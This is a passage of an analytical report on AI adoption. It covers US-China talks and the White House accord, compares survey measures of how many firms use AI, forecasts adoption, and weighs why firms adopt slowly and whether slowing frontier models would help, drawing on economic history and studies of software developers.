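Neither Washington nor Beijing welcomed Amodei's September proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI with technological barriers and preserve American dominance. That accusation is hard to dispel because Amodei also supports chip controls, so he is asking China to accept limits while trying to keep it behind.

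The two governments have nevertheless agreed to talk. Axios reported that after Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI. The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use the dialogue to develop joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways of checking them. The incident channel could help if an AI system attacked computers in both countries, but it does not commit either side to training models more slowly.

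On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

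Amodei wrote in November that the accord calls for steps similar to his plan for embedded evaluators, and that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. His speed limits were still a proposal. He wants Congress to set a minimum safety standard and let states go further.

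## How far adoption lags behind what models can do

In November 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI, according to the US Census Bureau. A Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives put the share at 78% in the same month. Measuring how far adoption lags behind what models can do requires first explaining this difference, and then finding out how much the firms in either count do with AI.

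### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a representative sample of employers whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about AI in any business function. A wholesaler that used AI only for its invoices could truthfully have answered no before the change and yes after it. Dror Poleg, who charts the series, therefore warns against reading the jump between the two versions as growth. Even under the old wording, the share of employers reporting AI use rose by 68% in the year to September 2025, as Allen (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

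Adoption as measured by the new question has grown more slowly. It started at about 18%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts it between 17% and 20% from mid-December to early May. The trade publication TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports 22% for July.

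British firms seem to be ahead, although the ONS, Britain's national statistics office, asks a different question, which is what AI technologies a business uses. In June 2026, 35% of firms with ten or more employees used at least one, up from about 12% in September 2023. The share was 28% among firms with fewer than ten employees and 49% among those with at least 250. It ranged from 13% in construction to 58% in information and communication. The ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) puts the share for British businesses of all sizes at about 25% in late December 2025.

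The Atlanta survey is part of a larger project in which Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026, *Firm Data on AI*) put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. Overall, 69% of firms used AI, with rates of 78% in the United States, 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. Text generation was the most common use, at 41% of firms, while 9% used robotics and 3% used autonomous vehicles. Larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, and firms with older directors were less likely to. Only 75% of firms expected to be using AI within three years, so if they are right, most of the firms that will use it by then already do.

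Of the large surveys, the consultancy McKinsey's reports the highest share of organisations using AI. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten respondents' organisations regularly use AI in at least one business function. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, the respondents came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

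Surveys of small businesses disagree just as much:

- SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports regular use by 21% of 1,320 British micro and small businesses.
- IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) gives 54% for a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which nearly all the respondents were small or medium-sized firms.
- The US Chamber of Commerce's figure is 66%, in Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*.
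- The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers 2,473 business owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | When | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Employers of all sizes | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | July 2026 | 22% |
| ONS | British firms with ten or more employees | At least one AI technology | June 2026 | 35% |
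| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives in four countries | At least one AI technology from a list | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, in The Tribune | Graduates of its small-business programme | AI use by the business | August 2026 | 86% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Staff at all levels, in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

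### Why the surveys disagree

The two American figures are both for November 2025, and they differ partly because the surveys weight firms differently. The Census Bureau's headline figure counts every firm equally, while the Atlanta survey gives a firm with 1,000 employees a hundred times the weight of a firm with ten. Suppose nine shops have ten employees each, a wholesaler has 110, and only the wholesaler uses AI. The adoption rate is then 10% if every firm counts equally and 55% if firms are weighted by employment. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, weighting by employment raises the bureau's figure from 18% to 32%.

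That leaves a gap of 46 percentage points. In conference slides from June 2026, Yotzov and colleagues say they sampled firms with at least ten employees, and that the median firm had about 250. But leaving out tiny firms makes little difference to a figure that counts workers, so most of the remaining gap must come from differences in the question asked and in who answered it.

Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list that included image processing, visual content creation and robotics, and let them tick as many as they liked. A list reminds people of uses they might not think of as AI. Their question also lacks the Census Bureau's two-week limit, so an executive whose firm makes a poster with an image generator every few months might answer yes in the Atlanta survey and no in the Census Bureau's.

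This cannot be the whole explanation either, because the ONS also asks about particular technologies and still gets only 49% for the largest British firms. The executives may know more about their firms than the people who fill in the official form. Or executives who agree to join a central bank's panel may run more modern firms than those who don't. Nobody seems to have tested these explanations by asking the same firms both questions.

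Surveys of workers show higher AI use than official surveys of businesses. The ONS found that 55% of British workers used AI for work or education in spring 2026, when 35% of firms with ten or more staff reported any use. The worker figure includes self-employed people and use for education, so the two figures aren't exactly comparable. But business surveys can also miss employees who use free chatbots without telling management. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that 19% of workers at small American businesses say adoption came mainly from employees trying tools by themselves, while 11% say it came mainly from management.

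Samples like Goldman Sachs's are useful for following one group over time, but they don't represent the average business well. An owner who completes a training programme for growing companies is probably more interested in new tools than one who doesn't. McKinsey's respondents are also unusual. Of the roughly 1,500 who answered questions about their own use of AI, 72% were executives or senior managers. The Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to how many American firms use AI. The executives' survey is a better guide to the larger firms where most people work, although its figure may be too high.

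### How much of the work AI does

Yotzov and colleagues also asked the executives how much they used AI themselves. In a typical week, 28% never used it, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours, and 7% for more than five hours. The researchers counted these answers as 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours, which gives an average of about 1.5 hours a week. The heaviest users account for more than a third of the total hours, and if they averaged 15 hours instead of 7.5, the overall average would be about two hours. But executives' use is growing quickly. In Britain it rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year.

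Ordinary employees use AI for about as long. American employees averaged 1.8 hours a week in December 2025, counting non-users as zero, and British employees averaged about two. In a 40-hour week, 1.8 hours is 4.5% of working time, close to the St Louis Fed's estimate of 5.7% for August 2025. Allen reports from another survey that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. If that share and the 1.8-hour average are both right, the average user spent about 4.4 hours a week with it.

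These hours measure how long people spend using AI, which is not quite the same as how much work it does. If the wholesaler's software processes 3,000 invoices overnight with nobody present, that work adds no hours. Hours will therefore become a worse measure as automation spreads, but this makes little difference so far, since only 6% of the AI users in the small-business survey that MHL News describes automate workflows with minimal human involvement.

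Firms' answers also suggest that most use is shallow. In the ONS survey, the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in almost three years, while the share of firms using any nearly tripled. Only 10% of adopters used AI extensively, and 15% said more than half of their employees used it in daily work. Among the Goldman Sachs graduates who used AI, 18% had fully integrated it into their main operations. McKinsey found deeper use, as 44% of organisations with AI said they were scaling it across the enterprise, up from 38% a year earlier. But "scaling" can mean anything from giving every employee a chatbot to redesigning a finance department.

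Regulated firms show most clearly that adopting AI is different from relying on it. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) covers 196 British financial firms. Of these, 86% used AI and 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Most of the agents recommended actions, and people made the decisions.

None of these measures compares what firms do with what the models could do for them, and neither does OpenAI's count of reasoning tokens.

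### What firms have gained

In the executives' survey, 89% said AI had not changed their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. Yotzov and colleagues counted a small effect in either direction as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, and estimated an average productivity gain of 0.29% and an average employment effect close to zero.

The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to cut employment by 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. British firms that expected cuts expected about two thirds of them to come from hiring fewer people. American employees instead expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, and productivity by only 0.9%.

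Sixty per cent of executives expected no change in productivity, and the 12% who expected a large gain account for well over half of the average forecast of 1.4%.

The forecast warrants caution. Yotzov and colleagues say that their executives predict sales and employment well, but in one of the paper's comparisons, firms that expected an extra 10 percentage points of sales growth got only about 5. Executives also know much more about next year's sales than about the effects of a new technology. McKinsey's respondents have already overestimated AI's effect on the size of their workforce. In 2025, 32% expected AI to shrink it within a year, and in 2026 only about half that share reported that it had.

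Newer British figures show a larger but still small gain. Heaton (2026), in *Half a per cent in three years*, quotes the Bank of England's November report, in which firms from the same British panel estimated that AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years; the previous winter's estimate was just under 0.3%. The Bank puts the new estimate at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year. British executives had forecast a gain of 1.9% over three years, which would require more than 0.6 points a year.

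The Straits Times' *AI is boosting UK productivity and harming jobs, says Bank of England* reports that Bank staff found "tentative signs" of improving productivity in industries that had adopted more AI. Software and IT consulting firms added 0.1 percentage points a year to UK productivity growth in 2023–2025, ten times their contribution in the decade before the pandemic. But productive firms are more likely to adopt AI in the first place, so these comparisons can't show how much of the improvement AI caused.

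Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives in the United States for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026) and found gains, especially in finance and high-skill services. This need not conflict with the finding that nine in ten firms saw no effect, since gains at a few firms can make the average positive.

Workers report much bigger benefits from AI for themselves than firms report for their finances. In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit. That 37% had barely changed in a year, although more organisations were scaling AI. People Matters, a human-resources publication, reports that 56% of the 4,454 chief executives in a PwC survey saw neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI. It also cites a survey by the company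 Section in which 19% of executives, but only 2% of non-managers, said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week. McKinsey's 80% may partly reflect its share of senior respondents, though the individual contributors in its sample gave almost the same answer.

Both sets of answers could be right. Suppose an employee spends 1.8 hours a week using AI on tasks that would otherwise have taken 2.4. She saves 0.6 hours, or 1.5% of a 40-hour week. If half of the saved time goes into extra output and the rest into shorter days or more polished emails, the firm gets 0.75% more output from her. She might well say AI makes her more productive, while her boss, whose sales move by several per cent a year for other reasons, might see no effect. On these assumptions, a couple of hours' use a week should produce only small gains, so finding small gains is weak evidence about what deeper use could achieve.

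### The case that adoption is fast

People who think AI is spreading quickly usually point to its use by individuals rather than firms. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that almost 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Personal computers had reached about 20% three years after the launch of the first IBM PC, and the internet about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025.

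Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison with computers leaves out how much people use the technology and what it costs them. A family that bought a computer in 1984 spent a lot of money and probably meant to use it. Someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe also counts as an adopter, but already owns the phone and internet connection. Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70% of ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with work. Individuals have adopted AI unusually fast, but that does not show that firms are reorganising around it unusually fast.

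Revenue is better evidence of serious use, because customers have to think the tools are worth paying for. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If both reports are accurate, their combined annualised revenue is well over twice the $50 billion a year that Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* gave for the whole of AI in late 2025. But annualised figures scale up a short recent period, so they overstate what a fast-growing company has received over the past year.

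Revenue can also grow without any new adopters. If 20 firms out of 100 each spend $1,000 a month on AI and later spend $3,000, revenue triples while adoption stays at 20%. So revenue can grow fast while the Census figures grow slowly, particularly if the most eager customers are increasing their spending faster than everyone else. A firm's spending on AI also reflects the benefit it expects, which may differ from the benefit it gets.

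Mint's article argued the opposite, that adoption had stalled. The share of working-age Americans who used generative AI at work every day had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in the year to August 2025. In another survey, use at work fell from 46% to 37% between June and September. Later figures mostly showed adoption growing, so any stall in 2025 didn't last. Among the executives' firms in Britain, adoption rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% the following winter, and the British Chambers of Commerce figure rose from 35% to 54% in about a year.

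AI is being adopted faster than computers were at first, but perhaps still too slowly for investors. JPMorgan estimated that it would take about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify big technology companies' spending until 2030. Adoption is also slow compared with the growth in what models can do, though the two may not be comparable.

### A forecast from two points

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. Adoption starts slowly, rises fastest when half of the possible users have joined, and then levels off. If *s* is the share of firms using AI and *t* is the time in months, the curve is

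ln[*s* / (1 − *s*)] = *a* + *kt*,

where *a* sets the starting point and *k* the speed. The fraction in brackets is the odds that a firm uses AI, and on a logistic curve the odds grow by the same percentage every month.

In the Census figures, the odds that a firm used AI were 0.18 ÷ 0.82 = 0.220 in November 2025 and 0.22 ÷ 0.78 = 0.282 in July 2026. The logarithm of the odds rose by 0.251 in those eight months, so *k* is 0.0313 a month. Half of firms will use AI when the odds reach 1. At this rate, that will take ln(1 ÷ 0.282) ÷ 0.0313, or about 40 months from July 2026, until November 2029.

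This forecast is weak because a logistic curve has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *k*, and will therefore pass exactly through any two rising points. There is no third point to show whether the curve fits. Other curves pass through the same two points and give very different dates:

| Assumption | When half of firms use AI |
|---|---|
| The share grows by the same percentage each month | Spring 2029 |
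| Logistic curve, with every firm eventually adopting | November 2029 |
| Logistic curve, with 70% of firms eventually adopting | July 2030 |
| The share grows by half a percentage point each month | March 2031 |
| Logistic curve, with 40% of firms eventually adopting | Never |

The forecast depends most on the ceiling, the share of firms that will eventually adopt AI, which can't be estimated from two data points. The ceiling depends partly on how many of the small firms that call AI "not applicable" are right. Rounding also affects the forecast: the standard logistic curve would reach half of firms in early 2031 if the true figures were 18.5% and 21.5%, but in early 2029 if they were 17.5% and 22.5%. The older Census data doesn't help much because the bureau changed the question.

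Firms' plans are a better guide over a few months, though they don't help with a forecast for 2029. In late 2025 just over 20% of American firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that firms' plans for the first half of 2025 were also about right. Their plans were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share of firms using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months and it grew by 14%.

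### Two series without a common unit

METR measures the progress of models by their time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of November 2025, at 320 minutes, though METR later reduced recent values by up to 20%. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic both estimate that horizons double about every four months. At that rate, the leading models would have reached 1,280 minutes, or about 21 hours, by July 2026. Nobody has confirmed this, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

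In those eight months, the horizon should have quadrupled, while the share of American firms using AI rose by about a fifth. If both trends continued until November 2029, the horizon would grow another thousandfold, to tasks that would take one person about 11 working years, but only half of firms would be using AI.

How large this gap looks, and how fast it seems to grow, depends on the scale. If both series are set to 100 in November 2025, the horizon reaches 400 by July 2026 and adoption reaches 122. But if the horizon is counted in doublings from a one-minute task, it rises from 8.3 to 10.3, or 24%, which is only slightly more than the 22% rise in adoption. Hours would be the better scale if a model with twice the horizon were worth twice as much to a firm, and doublings would be better if each one added the same value, but nobody has shown that either is true. A horizon measured at a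 50% success rate is also of little use to a wholesaler that needs 99% of its invoices to be right.

The size of the lag depends just as much on how adoption is measured. In Britain, the share of firms using AI nearly tripled in under three years, while the number of AI technologies per adopter rose by about 14% and productivity by perhaps 0.5%.

A lag is easier to define for a single task. If models first read invoices accurately enough for an auditor in March 2026, and half of wholesalers rely on them for this by March 2030, the lag is four years. It might be one year for translating product descriptions and fifteen for diagnosing patients. To measure such lags, researchers would have to test whether models meet the reliability each trade demands, and survey firms about particular tasks instead of about "AI".

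## Why adoption lags, and whether a slower frontier would help

Suppose researchers found that the lag for invoices was four years. They would still need to know why the wholesalers had been slow before they could say whether a slower frontier would shorten the lag. A firm can have several reasons at once, and slower model progress would affect each differently.

| Why firms adopt slowly | If model progress slowed | What would speed up adoption |
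|---|---|---|
| They have to reorganise first | Adoption would continue at about the same pace | Money, skills and time for the reorganisation |
| Models can't yet do the work | Adoption would slow down too | Better models |
| They are waiting for something better | Some firms would adopt sooner | Cheap upgrades, or a pause that firms believe in |
| Rules, liability or human checking hold them back | Little would change until the rules did | New rules, or faster ways to check |

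A complete halt to frontier development would narrow the gap between capability and use in every row, but only the firms that were waiting would adopt sooner.

### Reorganising first

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of slow reorganisation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists at the time couldn't explain why computers had done so little for productivity, and David pointed to electricity as a precedent. Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, yet in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

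In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power to each machine. Owners built upwards to keep the machines close to the shaft, and arranged them to suit the belts rather than the order of the work. The first owners to buy an electric motor often put it where the steam engine had stood, which saved some fuel and changed little else. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then spread out on one floor, with its machines in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest.

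Owners couldn't easily change an old factory in this way, and tearing down one that still worked would often have lost them money, so many were right to delay. A wholesaler that uses a model to enter invoices into its old approval process is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the rest of the factory as it was.

Technologies that change slowly can also spread slowly. In *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (2026), Ming Lu of the investment firm KKR notes that smartphones reached 80% of Americans in seven years, while enterprise resource planning software, which links a company's accounts, stock and orders, took 33 years to reach 57% of American firms. That software changed far less from year to year than AI does. Lu adds that only 21% of AI adopters have redesigned work from end to end, and that the 6% of organisations in McKinsey's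 survey with the largest profits from AI are three times as likely as others to have done so. Well-run firms may be better at both redesigning work and profiting from AI. Lu sums up his argument as "the faster we innovate, the slower we grow", but he blames the overhead that companies and governments have accumulated, which slower AI progress would not reduce.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) why measured productivity can dip during a reorganisation. Suppose a wholesaler has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop their normal work to redesign the firm's processes. Then they return to their jobs, and everyone produces 15% more than before.

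| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees doing normal work | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Employees redesigning processes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured output | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| Measured output per employee | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.15 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, but both figures are misleading. In the first two years, the ten employees produced a better process, but statisticians mostly don't count such things as output. From the third year, the statistics attribute all output to the current staff, although some of it comes from that earlier work. The actual improvement is 15%, and it took 20 person-years of labour.

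The same error can affect a whole economy. Official figures understate productivity growth while firms are rapidly building up assets of this kind, and overstate it when the assets begin to pay off. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that by the end of 2017, counting the hidden assets that went with computers and software would have put American productivity 15.9% above its official level. (They measured total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined.)

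An early dip in productivity doesn't show that the rise predicted by the J-curve will follow, because firms spending money on a useless technology would produce the same dip. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI has had only small effects on aggregate productivity so far, and they think the recent pickup in growth probably has older causes. These findings are compatible with both an early J-curve and a technology that does little. In *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum* (2026), San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly compares AI with electrification and the internet on a chart of ten-year average productivity growth. Electricity produced a long boom and the internet a smaller one. AI has not yet matched either, but a ten-year average would barely show a boom that began last year.

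If frontier development slowed, the ten employees would probably take as long to redesign their firm's processes. They might save some work if a new model would otherwise have made them start again. Microsoft tells customers that the pace of AI development has made any blueprint "provisional". But firms reorganise because they expect a return. A firm that would redesign its work for a 25% gain, but not for the 15% it can get from today's models, would drop the project if it learned that no better model was coming.

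### Models that can't do the work

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that large companies haven't transformed their work with AI because it is hard to get ordinary, humanlike labour out of the models, not because their managers are too set in their ways. He had spent many hours trying to get models to help edit his podcast.

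His main complaint is that models don't learn on the job. A new editor might do poor work for the first month, but she would notice which clips her boss rejected and gradually stop choosing similar ones. A model may do better than her on the first day but not have improved six months later. Its user can rewrite the instructions, but much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to write down.

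Patel also argued in December 2025 that AI models must still lack something employees have, because firms spend vast sums on wages and comparatively little on AI. Companies constantly hire people they barely know, even though a bad hire is expensive. An AI system as capable as a person would be easier to take on, he reasoned, because it could read all of a firm's documents in minutes and the firm could copy one that worked well.

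In a February 2026 interview, Amodei replied to Patel that slow diffusion was real and didn't come only from the limits of the models. He said that models were improving fast, and that their spread through the economy was fast by historical standards but not instant. Start-ups and individual programmers had taken up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, sooner than large companies, where lawyers and security staff have to approve new software. He also thought that models might not need to learn on the job to be extremely useful, and that developers might give them that ability within a year or two anyway.

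Amodei's comparison is a good one, although he has an obvious interest in saying that his product is ready. Everyone could buy the same model on the same day, so a missing capability can't by itself explain why some customers took so much longer than others. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026) similarly reports that start-ups are more willing than established companies to let AI develop products and fix bugs without supervision. Patel could answer that start-ups mostly write new code, which models handle well, while a bank has to maintain old systems that models struggle to understand.

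A small gain in reliability can also make a model worth using. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job correctly in 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰), assuming independent errors. At 99% per step, it does so in 82%. A firm might reject the model at 95% and adopt it at 99% without reorganising anything. For that firm, a slower frontier would delay adoption.

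Better models can also make reorganisation less work. Microsoft writes that AI now approaches every task "like a new hire on day one", and recommends that companies write "skills", structured directions for how they do a particular piece of work. Writing these directions is a complementary investment, and Microsoft sells products that help with it. But a model that could learn a firm's habits by watching would make much of it unnecessary. If models can adapt to existing firms in a way that electric motors could not adapt to old factories, firms will need less time than the history of electrification suggests, and a slower frontier would leave them doing the more laborious kind of reorganisation for longer.

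### Waiting for something better

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in *On Technological Expectations* (1976) that fast progress can slow adoption. A firm deciding whether to buy a machine should ask whether it would pay for itself and how soon a better one will appear. If buyers expect rapid improvement, many may sensibly wait.

Suppose it costs a firm 10 to connect a model to its systems. Today's model would save the firm 4 a year and next year's would save 6. The firm looks five years ahead, and we assume for simplicity that it values money in the fifth year as much as money now.

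| Choice | Savings over five years | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt today's model and keep it | 5 × 4 = 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait a year for the better model | 4 × 6 = 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Adopt now and upgrade next year for 2 | 4 + 4 × 6 = 28 | 12 | 16 |
| Adopt now and pay the full 10 again next year | 4 + 4 × 6 = 28 | 20 | 8 |

Waiting is better than adopting today's model and being stuck with it, as Rosenberg suggested. But if the firm can reuse most of its integration work, it does best by adopting now and upgrading next year. Compared with waiting, it gains 4 in savings during the first year and pays 2 for the upgrade. It should wait only if upgrading would cost more than 4. The size of next year's improvement doesn't affect that comparison, because the firm ends up with the same model either way.

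Interest makes waiting slightly more attractive, because the firm also postpones the first payment of 10. If the interest rate is 10% and each year's savings arrive at the end of the year, the firm should adopt now only if the upgrade costs no more than 3, compared with 4 without interest. The buyers Rosenberg had in mind also had to pay for the machine itself, while a firm usually rents an AI model by the month or by usage. If a better model appears, the firm can lose only the integration work.

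Now suppose governments stop frontier development for five years and the firm believes they will keep to it.

| | Better model next year | No better model for five years |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrading costs 2 | Adopts now, gains 16 | Adopts now, gains 10 |
| Upgrading costs 10 | Waits a year, gains 14 | Adopts now, gains 10 |

The pause brings adoption forward only where the integration work doesn't carry over to the new model, and even there it reduces the firm's total gain from 14 to 10. Other numbers would not reverse this result. A firm that forecasts correctly and can keep its old model can ignore any new model that isn't worth having, so the prospect of a better one can't leave it worse off.

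Firms don't always forecast correctly. If this firm waits a year for a model it expects to be worth 6, but the model is worth only 4, it gains 6 over the five years (4 × 4 − 10) instead of the 10 it could have gained. A pause would have prevented that mistake, but so would more honest claims from the seller. Early adoption can also help other firms. If rivals could learn lessons worth more than 4 from the firm's first year with AI, the pause would produce a combined gain for the firm and its rivals, although the firm itself would lose.

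A shorter pause could make firms wait longer. Suppose developers are barred from releasing anything next year but keep improving their methods, and in two years they release a model that saves 8 a year. If integration work doesn't carry over to the new model, adopting now still gains 10, but waiting two years gains 14 (3 × 8 − 10). The firm therefore waits two years instead of the one it would have waited without the pause. For a pause to bring adoption forward, it would have to be long, or firms would have to expect only modestly better models at the end of it.

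Nobody knows how many firms are delaying adoption because new models come out so often. Software companies probably have little reason to wait, because a programmer can try a new model in an afternoon. A hospital that must repeat its safety tests for every version has much more reason to wait.

### Rules, liability and human checking

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who co-leads a Federal Reserve task force on jobs and productivity, blames the law for slow adoption. In November 2026 he divided the economy into fast industries, such as technology and media, and slow ones, such as health care, education and housing, which he said "are not legally allowed to have rapid change". Brown reports that he expects AI's effect on the economy to disappoint both enthusiasts and pessimists. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen's Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* agrees with him about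 the law and adds that Congress, state legislatures and licensing boards set most of these barriers, so the Federal Reserve can't remove them by changing interest rates. Andreessen invests in technology companies and Cato is a libertarian think tank, so neither was likely to favor more regulation of the slow industries.

Lu puts many of the same industries in the slow half of the economy for a different reason. He follows the economist William Baumol, who observed that productivity is hard to raise in services such as teaching and nursing because they depend on people dealing with people. If Baumol was right, repealing the rules would achieve less than Andreessen hopes.

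Erik Wexler, who runs Providence, a large non-profit health system in the United States, gave a counterexample at the conference where Andreessen spoke. He said that AI tools that transcribe appointments were saving some of its doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. That is a chief executive's account of the doctors who benefited most, but it shows that AI can spread within a heavily regulated industry when the task itself needs no licence, such as typing up a consultation, even though rules may prevent it from prescribing drugs.

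The effect of a slower frontier depends on the rules firms face. Some rules make a firm pay for its mistakes. Suppose a model saves a hospital £4 on every letter it drafts, but one letter in 10,000 contains an error that costs the hospital £50,000. The expected cost of errors is £5 a letter, so the hospital should refuse the model. A better model that made half as many errors would cut that cost to £2.50, and the hospital should accept it. Under this kind of liability, firms need more reliable models, so slower progress would delay adoption.

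Other rules apply no matter how good the model is. If writing a report takes a doctor ten minutes and checking an AI draft takes six, a rule that a doctor must check every draft limits the saving to four minutes. A better model won't change that unless its drafts are also easier to check, and slowing AI development won't change it either. A slowdown would give legislators more time to revise such rules, but they have already had decades to revise many of them.

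People often drop checks that nobody requires. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined pull requests, or proposed code changes, in open-source software. Of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI, 79% had received no outside reviews or comments. Contributors with little responsibility for the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. Human checking slows adoption where an auditor or a hospital insists on it. Elsewhere, firms may move faster by dropping a safeguard they would later want back.

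### What happened to software developers

Software is the best place to test these explanations, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record what they do. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who began using AI tools with similar developers who didn't, and compared the two groups' work before and after. They measured the effect at several stages, from individual saved code changes ("commits") to finished products.

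| What they measured | Estimated effect of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits, with autocomplete | 40% more |
| Commits, after interactive agents as well | 140% more |
| Commits, after autonomous agents as well | 180% more |
| Projects | 50% more |
| Releases | 30% more |
| App downloads and user reviews | No corresponding rise |

The first three rows support Patel's view that capability matters. Autocomplete suggests the next few lines of code, while an autonomous agent can carry out a whole task. Programmers got much more done with the more capable tools. If AI progress had stopped at autocomplete, most of the rise in commits would probably not have happened.

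The rest of the table supports the explanations based on people and organisations. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it, approve it and persuade customers to use it. MIT Sloan gives the figures for projects and releases, and Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline from one stage to the next to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. If AI effort became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, firms would therefore raise the ratio of AI to human effort by only about 2.5%, because the two work best together.

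To see what this implies, let *A* be the amount of AI effort and *H* the amount of human effort, and set both to 1 at the start. If the two contribute equally, a standard formula with this elasticity gives an output of

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Tripling *A* while *H* stays the same raises output by 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but with any such formula, adding AI alone soon achieves little when humans are the bottleneck. A slower frontier would then reduce output only slightly. But this holds only while the division of labour stays the same, because a model that could take over the testing and approval would remove the bottleneck.

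That has begun to happen at one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The firm paid for AI tools and put no limit on their use, so its results are closer to the most a company could expect than to the average.

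Developers started using AI in different months, and He et al. compared each one's output before and after starting, adjusting for changes in output among co-workers whose AI use didn't change in those months. If an adopter's output rose by 30% while those co-workers' output rose by 10%, the estimated gain from AI would be about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10).

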